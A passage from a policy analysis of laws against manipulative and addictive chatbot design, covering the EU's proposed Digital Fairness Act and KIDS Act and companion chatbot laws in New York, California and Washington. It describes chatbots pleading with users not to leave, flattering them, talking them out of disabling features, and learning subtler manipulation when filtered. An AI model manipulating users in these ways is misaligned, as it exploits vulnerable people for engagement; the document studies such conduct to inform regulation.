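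Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, money worries, distress or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure, and that companies infer such weaknesses from people's behaviour. Chatbots are unusually well placed to do this because people tell them how they feel. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, simulated users showed their vulnerability through hints of gullibility or dependence, which are much less serious than a grave misfortune. A test based on the gravity of someone's circumstances could therefore miss people whom a model has learned to identify.

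### Ten banned patterns, on screen and in speech

A new part of the proposal's Annex I lists dark patterns that would be unfair in all circumstances, so an authority wouldn't need to assess their effect case by case. Domínguez de Olazábal confirms that the published list has ten entries and mentions fake notifications, repeated attempts to reverse a decision and needlessly complicated ways to refuse. Eastmoney lists all ten from a draft that journalists saw shortly before publication, so the final wording may differ.

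Most of these patterns began as tricks with buttons and boxes, but a chatbot could use many of them in conversation. The examples below are invented.

| Pattern on the draft list | How a chatbot might do it |
| --- | --- |
| Making it much harder to cancel than to sign up | It handles cancellations itself and keeps changing the subject |
| Hiding the price or automatic renewal | Asked what it costs, it gives only the price of the first month |
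| Falsely suggesting that the user has no other choice | "You'll lose me unless you upgrade", when the free version will continue |
| False or unqualified claims about supply or popularity | "Nearly everyone who talks to me goes premium" |
| Stressing scarcity repeatedly during checkout | Only if it sells something within the chat |
| Ticking boxes in advance for extra items | Mostly a matter for the screen |
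| Presenting refusal as the wrong choice | "Someone who cared about us wouldn't say no" |
| Asking repeatedly for a settled decision to be reversed | It pleads again after a second goodbye |
| Confusing double negatives | Possible, but easier on a settings page |
| Faking a notice that someone has contacted the user | "Mia has been trying to reach you", where Mia is a character |

If the app did generate a message from Mia, the company could say that the notice in the last entry was true, and a user who knows that Mia is software may agree. The ban makes more sense if "someone" means a person, but then a companion app could send such notices all day as long as its characters were obviously fictional.

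Speech also makes mistakes harder to control. A language model might invent a claim about popularity in one conversation out of ten thousand, which an inspector is less likely to catch than a false countdown that a designer has built into a page. Even one such claim might be illegal. In a 2015 case about a cable company, the EU's Court of Justice held that giving wrong information to a single customer can be an unfair practice, even if the company made an honest mistake. If courts apply this reasoning to the new blacklist, companies will be liable for false claims their chatbots make about price, supply or popularity, although an isolated error should bring only a small penalty, if any.

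The invented companion might not be covered by the list because it pleads only once. One plea isn't a repeated request, and "please stay a little longer" doesn't clearly present leaving as wrong. The draft entry on repeated requests would apply more clearly if the woman said goodbye again and got another plea. A second goodbye would probably be common, since most people in the experiments who stayed after a plea soon said again that they were leaving. A company could respond by limiting its chatbot to one plea per conversation. Whether one plea every evening for a year would then count as repetition depends on whether each goodbye is a new decision.

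Article 10(3) would let the Commission add or change patterns on the list through delegated acts, without a new law. For example, it could add emotional appeals to departing users if companies turned to those after the first ten bans. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over this power, because the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature, and a new outright ban may be one. Sibony and colleagues support the power and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including offline practices.

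### What Article 17 would require

Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) write in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and the recently proposed KIDS Act, which concerns minors, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

Article 17 addresses features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and certain AI interactions. The draft described by Eastmoney also covered notifications unrelated to a user's own activity, and it specified AI systems that simulate a human relationship to encourage people to keep interacting. Companies could keep these features but would have to let adults turn them off.

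This would cover the invented companion quite well, because the companion simulates a relationship and uses it to prolong the conversation. The woman would have a right to switch the behaviour off, but the company could keep pleading with her until she did, unless Article 10 stopped it.

The AI category, as the press reported it, might not cover a general-purpose chatbot. If the chatbot ends every answer with "There's one more thing most people get wrong about this. Want to hear it?", it doesn't simulate a relationship, so the category could miss the kind of hint that kept people longest in the experiments on goodbyes. An authority might be able to use the article's broader idea of features that encourage excessive use. Article 17 also gives the Commission delegated powers, which might let it deal with such hints later.

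The words "compulsive or excessive" could also be disputed. Companies could deny that their products are addictive by citing the trial in which word games were more habit-forming than a companion, or the Character.AI users who quit within a year. Naming simulated relationships in the law would spare authorities much of this argument, as the blacklist does for dark patterns.

### Switching off a trained habit

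Autoplay is a separate function, so an engineer can add an off switch for it in an afternoon. How hard it is to do the same for a chatbot's plea to keep talking depends on which part of the product produces the plea.

If the app sends a canned message whenever someone says goodbye, the company can stop sending it. If the chatbot pleads with users to stay because of a written instruction to play a character who hates being alone, the company can use a different instruction for users who have opted out. Neither remedy has to be perfect, but an inspector could check both fairly easily.

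If a chatbot has learned in training to plead with users who say goodbye, the company has no separate component to switch off. It could instruct the model to accept goodbyes politely. This costs little, but models don't always follow instructions that conflict with their trained behaviour. A second model could check each reply to a farewell and reject the manipulative ones, but when Williams and colleagues filtered training conversations in a similar way, the result was sometimes subtler manipulation. The company could also train another version of the model without the reward that produced the pleas, which is more thorough but costs more. Finally, it could adjust the model's internal activity, as researchers did in the British trial of relationship-seeking behaviour, which would give it something close to an adjustable control over the pleading.

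All of these methods would probably reduce the number of pleas without eliminating them. Suppose the chatbot pleads in 40% of goodbyes with the feature on and 4% with it off. Someone who chats every evening would go from 146 pleas a year to about 15. That is a real improvement, but the setting is labelled "off", and Article 17 would need a standard for deciding whether 15 is few enough.

The scope of the switch matters at least as much. A company could offer a single switch that removes the character's name, memory and warmth along with its pleas to stay. Many users would refuse to use it, judging by the reaction when Replika removed erotic role-play. The company would have formally complied while ensuring that almost nobody used the switch. Lawmakers could prevent this by requiring separate switches for behaviours that users might reasonably want to control independently, such as affection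 during a conversation and pressure at the end of it.

A chatbot can also try to talk a user out of turning off a feature. A model trained for engagement could easily generate a reply such as "If you turn that off, I won't really be me any more." Article 29 would forbid any conduct that undermines compliance with the new digital rules, including through interface design. It should cover a company whose chatbot talks users out of exercising their rights, even if nobody scripted the chatbot's replies.

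An off switch would not work well for sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that people tend not to notice when a chatbot is flattering them, so few would look for a control that makes it disagree with them.

### Off by default or an off switch

The Commission considered a stricter rule that would switch addictive features off by default. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Commission's 2025 consultation asked about giving consumers more control over these features or switching them off by default, possibly only for minors, and letting people opt in. Domínguez de Olazábal reports that the impact assessment considered switching them off by default for everyone but rejected the idea, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience.

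The consultation gave the Commission some support for going further. Agence Europe's *European citizens want Commission to take stronger action to regulate addictive designs* reports that 72% of respondents wanted new binding rules. Among those who favoured EU action on addictive design, 58% preferred an opt-in. People chose whether to respond, so these figures don't represent European opinion in general, and the 58% also excludes anyone who opposed EU action.

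The choice of default matters because most people never change their settings. Suppose a million adults use a companion app and one in ten would ever change this setting. If the pleas were on by default with an off switch, 100,000 adults would avoid them, compared with 900,000 if the pleas were off by default. Neither number measures how many people wanted the pleas, so lawmakers would in effect be deciding for the majority either way.

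The Commission's concern about the consumer experience is reasonable for some features. A language learner may like a daily streak, and someone who downloads a companion app presumably wants a companion. If the simulated relationship were off by default, the app would ask about it on the first screen and nearly everyone would say yes. But probably few adults would opt in to a chatbot that begs them to stay when they try to leave. Making that kind of feature opt-in is close to banning it, and consumers should lose little as a result. Setting defaults feature by feature would therefore work better than applying one rule to everything Article 17 covers.

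Domínguez de Olazábal fears that off switches will repeat the history of cookie banners, in which companies made privacy choices so tedious that people came to blame the law. This is a good warning about badly designed controls, but it also counts against an opt-in rule, because companies use the banners to ask for the consent that EU law already requires for most tracking cookies. If features were off by default, every company would have a reason to nag users to turn them on. The blacklist's entry on repeated requests would help, but it wouldn't stop the first request.

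Companies might also use the switch as a defence. A feature manipulative enough to break Article 10 should remain illegal even if users can disable it. Domínguez de Olazábal asks lawmakers to clarify how Articles 10 and 17 fit together, since companies would otherwise answer complaints by pointing to their settings page. One sentence saying that compliance with Article 17 is no defence under Article 10 would be enough.

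### What the Commission expects to save

The impact assessment estimates that the Act would save consumers €88.4 billion between 2025 and 2035, according to Eastmoney. Including the value of lost time, the benefit would be €13.7 billion a year. Businesses would pay about €678 million a year to comply, a twentieth of that annual benefit.

The first figure works out at between €8 billion and €9 billion a year, which leaves around €5 billion for time saved, or about €11 for each of the EU's roughly 450 million residents. At €10 an hour, the Commission appears to expect the whole Act to save the average person little more than an hour a year. Most of the expected benefit is money saved on things like subscriptions that people meant to cancel. The estimate therefore isn't much evidence about what a rule on addictive chatbots would achieve.

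The projected savings may also be optimistic. *EU to make addictive app features easier to switch off* (Kitson, 2026) gives an official figure of €10.3 billion a year for consumers' losses from problematic digital practices. If both figures count the same kind of loss, the Act would have to prevent about four fifths of it. That would be remarkable for any consumer law, although the losses might otherwise grow and leave more to prevent.

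### Campaigners, industry and the case for restraint

Campaigners mostly like the blacklist and dislike Article 17. *Breaking the Extractive Digital Business Model* (2026), from EDRi, the network of digital rights groups where Domínguez de Olazábal works, had proposed tougher rules. These would presume addictive design unfair when a product removes cues to stop or uses emotional profiling, and would require any feature that encourages people to spend time or money to be off by default. EDRi also called for a ban on emotionally manipulative framing.

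A presumption would be especially helpful for chatbots because the company, which holds the training records and usage data, would have to show that its design was fair. However, "emotional profiling" could describe any chatbot that notices a user is upset and responds kindly. EDRi's ban on manipulative framing would cover the invented plea more directly than anything in the Commission's proposal, but courts would have to distinguish manipulative expressions of emotion from ordinary ones.

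Industry mainly argues that the EU doesn't need another law. Apple, Google, TikTok and others told the consultation that existing rules already address these harms, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*, which grants the argument only "surface appeal". PYMNTS's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) also says that consumer, data protection and platform law already partly cover many of the practices. Germany's government objected in October 2026, shortly before publication. It wanted to amend the existing consumer directives instead, and said the case for turning the main one into a regulation hadn't been sufficiently proven.

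*Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026), from the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, takes the more moderate position that the Act should balance competitiveness, a high level of consumer protection and a genuine single market. These aims can support one another, since a company that sells in every member state may prefer one regulation to 27 national versions of a directive, even if the regulation is stricter.

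The argument about existing law is partly right. Domínguez de Olazábal concedes that consumer law often prohibits deceptive design already, but says this hasn't stopped the practices from spreading. The EU's consumer protection commissioner, Michael McGrath, has cited a finding that 97% of popular platforms use dark patterns. If so many companies break a rule, or come close to breaking it, the rule may be vague or nobody may be enforcing it. The blacklist addresses the vagueness, but enforcement needs investigators. In Kitson's report, the consumer group Euroconsumers makes the same point about the new rules.

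The industry's argument is weaker for chatbots than for social networks and online shops, because Article 25 excludes most chatbots and the AI Act requires significant harm to be likely. That leaves the old directive, which was written before the attention economy and companion chatbots. Whether it applies when a chatbot keeps someone talking for an extra twenty minutes without payment depends on interpretation.

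Large technology companies and trade associations have also lobbied outside the consultation to weaken or halt the Act, according to research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying in Brussels, relayed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. After publication, critics quoted in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) said the Commission had chosen "to bow to the tech bros".

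The record doesn't establish that lobbying led the Commission to reject having addictive features off by default. When its head of consumer law, Maria-Myrto Kanellopoulou, described the options in early 2025, her example was giving users a real way to turn addictive features off, which is roughly what the Commission proposed. Off by default was also under consideration at that stage. The reason for rejecting it, disruption to business models, is one that companies had an interest in raising, but officials could also have thought of it themselves. The Commission retreated more clearly on advertising. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the impact assessment's preferred option included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the proposal's article on personalised advertising omits it.

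### Fines and timetable

The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for "widespread infringements with a Union dimension", which under current rules means harm in at least two thirds of member states that together have at least two thirds of the EU's population. Benton (2026), in *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices*, attributes the 6% fine to a separate enforcement reform, while EU Internet Law & Policy Blog places it in Article 35(6) of the Act. The two proposals depend on each other because the Commission would investigate under the reform and can enforce only rules that apply directly.

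National authorities would remain responsible for a companion app that was popular in three countries. In joint cross-border cases, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of the company's turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the authorities couldn't establish that turnover. For a small developer, €2 million could be the larger amount.

Neither the Parliament nor the Council had taken a position by 12 November 2026, the day after publication, and both usually need many months to do so. The Parliament seems likely to be receptive because it called for legislation against addictive design in December 2023, according to its *Digital Fairness Act* page.

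Companies would have 12 months to comply after the Digital Fairness Act enters into force. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers this short for a law that affects almost every consumer website and app. The Digital Services Act took 23 months from proposal to entry into force. At the same pace, the Digital Fairness Act would enter into force in October 2028, and adults could demand the off switch from October 2029.

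## Disclosures and reminders to take a break

A company can comply with most disclosure rules by adding a sentence or two to the screen, without changing how the chatbot behaves. According to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*, New York was the first US state to require such safeguards for AI companions. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025, and California's followed on 1 January 2026. The EU has required a simpler notice since August 2026.

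### What New York and California require

The table compares New York's law with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243. The text of the New York law comes from AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025).

| | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must be told that the chatbot isn't human | Every user | Anyone, if a reasonable person would take it for a human; known minors in any case |
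| Timing | At the start of an interaction, but no more than once a day, then at least every three hours | At least every three hours for known minors; otherwise not specified |
| Suggestion to take a break | No | Yes, in the three-hour reminder to known minors |
| Self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address users' expressions of it; referral to a crisis service | A published protocol to stop the chatbot producing such content; referral to a crisis service |
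| Annual report | No | From July 2027 |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | Anyone injured by a violation |
| Money | Penalties of up to $15,000 a day | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |

An adult in California who signs up for a chatbot advertised as an AI companion may never see a notice that it's AI, because a reasonable person wouldn't mistake it for a human. In New York, she would see one every day she used it.

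At Goutbeek's figure of 93 minutes a day, the average Character.AI user wouldn't reach the three-hour reminder even in a single sitting. Neither statute defines a "continuing" interaction. A teenager who has four 50-minute chats in an evening has spent over three hours with the chatbot, but the company could argue that the clock restarted with each chat.

The self-harm rules are harder for companies to follow because their software has to recognise a crisis before it can refer anyone to a hotline. From July 2027, California will also require an annual report to its Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. The California Legislature's *SB 243* analyses an earlier version of the bill that would have required independent audits and counts of how often users showed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject. The final law requires companies to report only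 the number of crisis referrals and a description of their protocols. A company whose chatbot misses most distressed users will therefore report a low number of referrals, which may look reassuring.

New York's maximum penalty is about $5.5 million a year, which would hurt a small app far more than it would hurt OpenAI. The statute doesn't specify whether failing to notify a million users in one day counts as one violation or a million.

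California's private right of action, which lets injured people sue, has drawn attention because it could lead to large damages claims, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. But the claimant must show that the violation caused an injury. A family could plausibly argue that a missing crisis referral contributed to a teenager's self-harm. It would be much harder to blame the self-harm on a missing notice that the chatbot was software if the teenager already knew that.

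### How the definitions treat three products

California defines a companion chatbot mainly by what it can do. It must give adaptive, human-like responses and be able to meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. The New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) instead defines an AI companion by what it is designed to do, which is to simulate a sustained human relationship. It must do this by remembering earlier interactions, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters.

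California's and New York's laws both cover an app with a virtual girlfriend that remembers the user's birthday and asks, unprompted, why he seems sad. If the company removed the unprompted questions, it could argue that New York's law no longer applied, even though the chatbot would be just as capable of forming a relationship. California's definition would still cover it.

General-purpose chatbots are harder to classify. California exempts bots used "only" for purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, and a chatbot that some people regularly confide in isn't used only for those purposes. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that California's definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots. New York exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance. A company could rely on its advertising to claim that exemption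 even if many users treated the product as a friend.

A shop's bot that tracks parcels and handles refunds is outside both laws, but it could lose its exemption by becoming too friendly. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a virtual concierge whose hotel hopes guests will like it enough to keep talking to it and perhaps book a longer stay. If a shop's bot remembered a customer's divorce and asked how she was coping, the shop could no longer easily claim that the bot was used only for customer service.

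These disclosures and reminders would not stop the invented companion from begging its user to stay. She had been talking for an hour, so she wouldn't have reached the three-hour reminder. In New York she would have seen a notice at the start, but the chatbot could still plead with her afterwards. It could also include the disclosure in its plea: "I know I'm not human, but I'll miss you."

### The EU's single notice

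Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that users learn, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with AI. The duty covers customer-service bots as well as companions, so it mostly avoids the arguments about definitions in New York and California. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

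The Act makes an exception where it is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. This resembles California's test for adults and has a similar effect on an app that openly sells AI friends. The article doesn't require the notice to be repeated or to mention a break.

Article 50(3) separately requires a business that uses an emotion recognition system to tell the people exposed to it. This duty may matter more to people who talk to companions aloud, because the Act limits the term to systems that infer emotions from biometric data. It could cover a companion that detects sadness in someone's voice, but not one that detects it in typed messages.

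### What disclosure changes

Telling people that they are talking to a machine can greatly change how they respond if they would otherwise have believed it was human. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to receive sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot. The chatbot sold as well as proficient workers when it didn't identify itself, but identifying itself at the start of the call cut purchases by about 80%. Customers who had been told were curter with it and thought it less knowledgeable and empathetic. The effect may be smaller now that people are more used to talking to AI, but the experiment is a good argument for banning companies from concealing that a chatbot is a machine.

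Disclosure seems to do much less to weaken an argument. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some that an AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points on average, and the labels made no significant difference even though more than nine in ten people believed them. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labels didn't weaken the influence of personal advice either.

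These results can be reconciled. A sales call can succeed only if the customer stays on the line, and someone who dislikes talking to machines can hang up. Someone who has already read an argument may judge it on its merits, whoever wrote it. People who open a companion app have already decided to talk to a machine, so telling them so probably gives them little reason to leave.

There is less evidence about attachment. The month-long ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues didn't test whether reminding people that the chatbot was an AI made any difference. A direct test would give some users of companion chatbots daily notices and others none, then compare their dependence after several months.

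### Whether reminders shorten sessions

The best evidence on reminders comes from other products. In 2024, Kentucky Public Radio reported on internal TikTok documents about a tool that set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers. They could continue past the limit by entering a passcode. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Online gamblers also responded weakly to pop-up messages. Auer and Griffiths (2015), in *Testing Normative and Self-Appraisal Feedback in an Online Slot-Machine Pop-Up in a Real-World Setting*, studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot-machine games. When the message was simple, 0.67% of sessions ended after it appeared. A new version, which told players how unusual such long sessions were and corrected some common false beliefs about gambling, roughly doubled this to 1.39%.

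A companion user may be easier to interrupt than a gambler chasing a loss, so these numbers don't apply directly to companion chatbots. Still, both tools reached people much sooner than a three-hour reminder would reach most companion users. A character could also respond to the reminder with "Ignore that silly message, we were just getting to the good part," which neither New York's law nor SB 243 forbids.

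### When a reminder may do harm

In *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky* (2026), Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, who study public health and communication, argue that mandatory reminders might hurt the people they are meant to protect. They point out that users who seek out a companion already know what it is, and that some confide in it because it isn't a person who could judge them or gossip. If someone has nobody else to talk to, repeated reminders that her companion isn't human could make her feel more alone.

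New York's law requires a companion chatbot to tell a user after three hours of conversation that they aren't communicating with a human, and the company can't postpone the message. A widower who is talking to the chatbot late at night about his wife may ignore the message if he is calm. If he has just written that nobody would notice if he disappeared, the message could be cruel.

This argument is plausible for some users, but no trial has established how many of them reminders distress, or how badly. Reminders may also help people who have begun to believe that the chatbot is conscious or have lost track of time. The argument seems stronger against repeatedly telling people that they are talking to an AI than against telling them how long they have been talking, which they may not know. "You've been chatting for three hours, and it's 2 a.m." gives the widower a reason to go to bed without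 belittling his conversation. New York's law doesn't require the notice to include the duration or the time, but a company could add them.

Companies also have some control over timing. The New York law requires a notice "at least" every three hours, so a chatbot that detects a calm moment after two and a half hours could send it then. If the user is in crisis, the referral to a hotline should come first.

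### California replaces its reminder

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a second companion law, SB 1119, also called Adam's Law. It is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, and OpenAI supported it (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the new law deletes all of SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour reminder. The deletion takes effect with the law on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't begin until 1 July. For those six months, California's companion chatbot laws won't require break reminders for children or reasonable measures against sexually explicit content for known minors, though other laws still restrict such material. The gap looks like a drafting mistake. Companies that have already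 built these protections would be foolish to remove them.

From July, a child's session will end after one hour by default, with a limit of two hours a day across all the companion chatbots one company controls. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. If the user of the invented companion had been 15, her session would have ended at about the time she tried to say goodbye. She could still have opened another company's app, because the daily limit doesn't apply across companies.

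Children must also get usage reminders and periodic notices that they are talking to AI, in language suited to their age. The law sets no interval for either, but a three-hour interval would be useless if sessions were limited to one hour. The law also prohibits chatbots from discouraging breaks and from simulating friendship in several ways.

SB 243 protects minors only if the company knows their age, so companies have little reason to ask. The new law, SB 1119, requires companies to either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Eichen and Leong expect apps to rely largely on an age signal from the phone's operating system. Chatbots on the web will need another method, and under draft rules, users stating their own age won't be enough.

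New York has kept its notice for all users. In October 2026 it separately banned a dozen "unsafe" companion features for minors, starting on 1 January, according to Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. Disclosure rules could face their own challenge, since the trade group NetChoice is already contesting California's mental health warnings for social media as compelled speech, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*.

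### The first lawsuits

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, reminded AI companies in a November 2025 open letter that the state's law was in effect (WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025)). OpenAI has added break reminders to ChatGPT, although New York's law may not cover ChatGPT. In California, families have begun to use their right to sue.

EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026) describes a suit filed on 4 November over Google's Gemini. A 13-year-old girl began using Gemini heavily through Google search on a school laptop, and by March 2026 she was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it. Her lawyers allege that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. They claim breach of SB 243, defective design and negligence.

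The case could settle whether California's definition covers a general-purpose chatbot. Google could argue that a search feature is a tool for finding information, while the girl's lawyers can cite the messages as evidence that the feature was capable of meeting her social needs. The school laptop may also help them show that Google knew she was a minor.

A second suit, reported in December, concerns PolyBuzz, the app that used manipulative replies most often in the audit by De Freitas and colleagues. A mother alleges that her nine-year-old daughter saw an advertisement for it on YouTube, downloaded it without an age check and spent days in sexually explicit role-play (Focal News' *Bay Area Mother Sues Google and PolyBuzz Developer* (2026)). PolyBuzz's maker could argue that it didn't know the girl was a child, a defence that SB 1119's age rule will largely remove.

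The mother is also suing Google, which ran the advertisement and offered the app in its store. SB 243 defines an operator as anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available" to a user in California. If a court decides that this definition includes app stores, Google and Apple could be liable when companion apps they didn't build lack notices and crisis protocols.

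## Limits on simulated friendship and attachment

Some newer laws and proposals restrict how a chatbot may behave towards its user. Washington State has banned chatbots from using a list of emotional tactics on minors. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would forbid designs that are likely to make minors emotionally dependent. A Chinese draft regulation would require companies to look for dependence and intervene, and a US Senate bill would bar minors from using companion chatbots. Most of these rules require someone to tell harmful dependence from ordinary attachment, which is hard even for people who know the user well.

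### The tactics Washington bans

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies if a company knows that a user is under 18 or directs its chatbot at minors. The company must then take reasonable measures to prevent "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The law names eight:

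- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or company
- praising the user excessively to build attachment or prolong use
- acting as a romantic partner or building a romantic bond
- simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to end a conversation, cut down or delete the account
- promoting isolation from family and friends, or exclusive reliance on the chatbot for emotional support
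- encouraging the user to keep things from parents or other trusted adults
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the user needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as a condition of keeping the relationship

The invented companion tells its user that it gets lonely when she leaves, which is almost exactly what the list describes. The law wouldn't protect her because she is an adult, but the show of loneliness would be illegal if she were 15 and the company knew it. It is less clear whether the law would also ban the chatbot's hint that it was about to tell her something. In the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, such hints worked after only five minutes of chat, so a company could argue that they prolong a conversation rather than an emotional relationship. The ban on discouraging breaks might still cover the hint, and a court could recognise other techniques because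 the eight listed are examples.

Several entries cover only praise or statements "designed" to have a certain effect. A company whose model learned in training to flatter users could reply that nobody designed it to, much as OpenAI said of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. The entry on simulated loneliness doesn't contain the word "designed", so it should cover pleas that a model picked up in training. The legislature could have avoided the problem by writing "likely to" throughout.

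Some of the bans could also prohibit harmless or helpful replies. "Come back tomorrow and tell me how the exam went" prompts a teenager to return, but a caring relative might say the same. A 17-year-old who is writing a love story with a chatbot needs it to play the other character. A gay teenager with hostile parents may be safer if a chatbot tells him that he doesn't have to come out yet, although this comes close to encouraging him to withhold information from them. A court could find that a company acted reasonably in allowing such replies, but a cautious company will probably block them anyway.

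The Washington State Legislature's original bill banned three listed techniques outright and protected only users whom the company knew to be minors. The final law covers more behaviour but requires companies only to take reasonable measures. That standard suits language models, because no company can guarantee that a model will never produce a certain kind of sentence. In a lawsuit, much would depend on what the company had tested and how quickly it fixed the problems it found.

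Jon Pincus, who writes a privacy newsletter, told legislators that the list left out the most powerful technique, a chatbot's use of the first person (Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*). The final law doesn't ban it either, though it bars chatbots from claiming to be human. The experiments offer limited support for Pincus's claim. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering advice swayed people as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one, so making a chatbot call itself "this system" might annoy users without making it less persuasive.

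### Who can enforce Washington's law

Governor Bob Ferguson signed the law on 24 March 2026. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* notes that it lets individuals sue. A violation automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so neither private plaintiffs nor the attorney general has to argue that the tactic was unfair.

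According to LexBlog, Washington's right to sue doesn't include statutory damages, fixed sums that a claimant can collect without proving the size of a loss. Oregon's companion chatbot law, SB 1546, does include them. Washington's consumer law also limits private claimants to compensation for injury to their business or property. If a chatbot persuaded a girl to spend $300 of her father's money on gifts to keep their friendship, he could sue to get it back. If she became depressed instead, he would need another legal basis, such as negligence. The attorney general can seek penalties without proving either kind of loss.

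HB 2225 doesn't require companies to find out how old their users are, so a company that makes a chatbot for general audiences has a reason not to ask, as under California's first companion law. Adults get a notice that the chatbot isn't human, a crisis protocol, and protection from chatbots that claim to be people, but the law doesn't stop a chatbot from pleading with them to stay in the conversation.

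The definition of a companion covers any system that gives adaptive, human-like responses in ordinary language and can sustain a relationship across several interactions, however the company markets it. ChatGPT, which can remember earlier conversations, would probably qualify. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* reports that companions are hard to distinguish from customer-service bots under both Washington's and Oregon's laws.

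### The other state laws of 2026

Ten of the 16 state chatbot laws that JCOTS counted have specific provisions for minors. Several states copied California's SB 243, and most of the proposals draw on the same few types of rule:

- **Honesty about what the chatbot is:** regular notices that it isn't human, and limits on posing as a licensed medical professional.
- **Crisis protocols:** detecting talk of suicide or self-harm and referring users to help.
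- **Reporting:** annual figures on safety and harmful incidents.
- **Protections for minors:** limits on sexual content, unpredictable rewards and manipulative design.

Only the protections for minors restrict the relationship itself. Oregon's law, as MultiState describes it, requires companies to prevent chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with minors. A chatbot's simulated dependence is easier to identify in a transcript than a child's actual dependence on the chatbot. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) warns companies that complying with SB 243 isn't enough in Washington or Oregon, because SB 243 has no comparable ban on manipulative engagement. California and New York have since passed limits on how companion chatbots may interact with minors.

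Politics helps explain the focus on children. A December 2025 White House order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but made an exception for child safety. JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for this reason. In its own review, JCOTS found documented emotional harm among adults as well, and little research on minors.

*A View from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, comments that in many ways these bills "seek to regulate loneliness". The phrase fits some of the rules better than others. A lonely teenager in Washington can still talk to a chatbot every evening, and the law mainly restricts what the company may do to keep her talking. But when lawmakers ban chatbot romance with all minors, they are deciding which artificial relationships are healthy, including for a 17-year-old who may already be dating.

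### What the EU's KIDS Act would require

The European Commission put forward its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* on 17 September 2026. The proposal's best-known measure would stop children under 15 from opening accounts by themselves on certain social networks and video platforms. Article 14 deals with chatbots.

The proposal would apply to both "AI companions" and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. It defines the two separately, but Roeingh points out that the distinction has little legal significance because the duties are the same. Covering both avoids the mistake of regulating only products sold as friends. In a 2025 UK survey of teenage companion users cited by JCOTS, ChatGPT was the preferred companion, at 78%. The outer boundaries of the definitions are still hard to predict.

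Providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". An authority would need to show that the chatbot simulates a relationship in a way that is likely to cause dependence. It wouldn't have to find a child who had become dependent, or prove significant harm as it must under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said chatbots would no longer be able to act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement overstates the restriction, which covers features likely to create dependence but still allows companionship.

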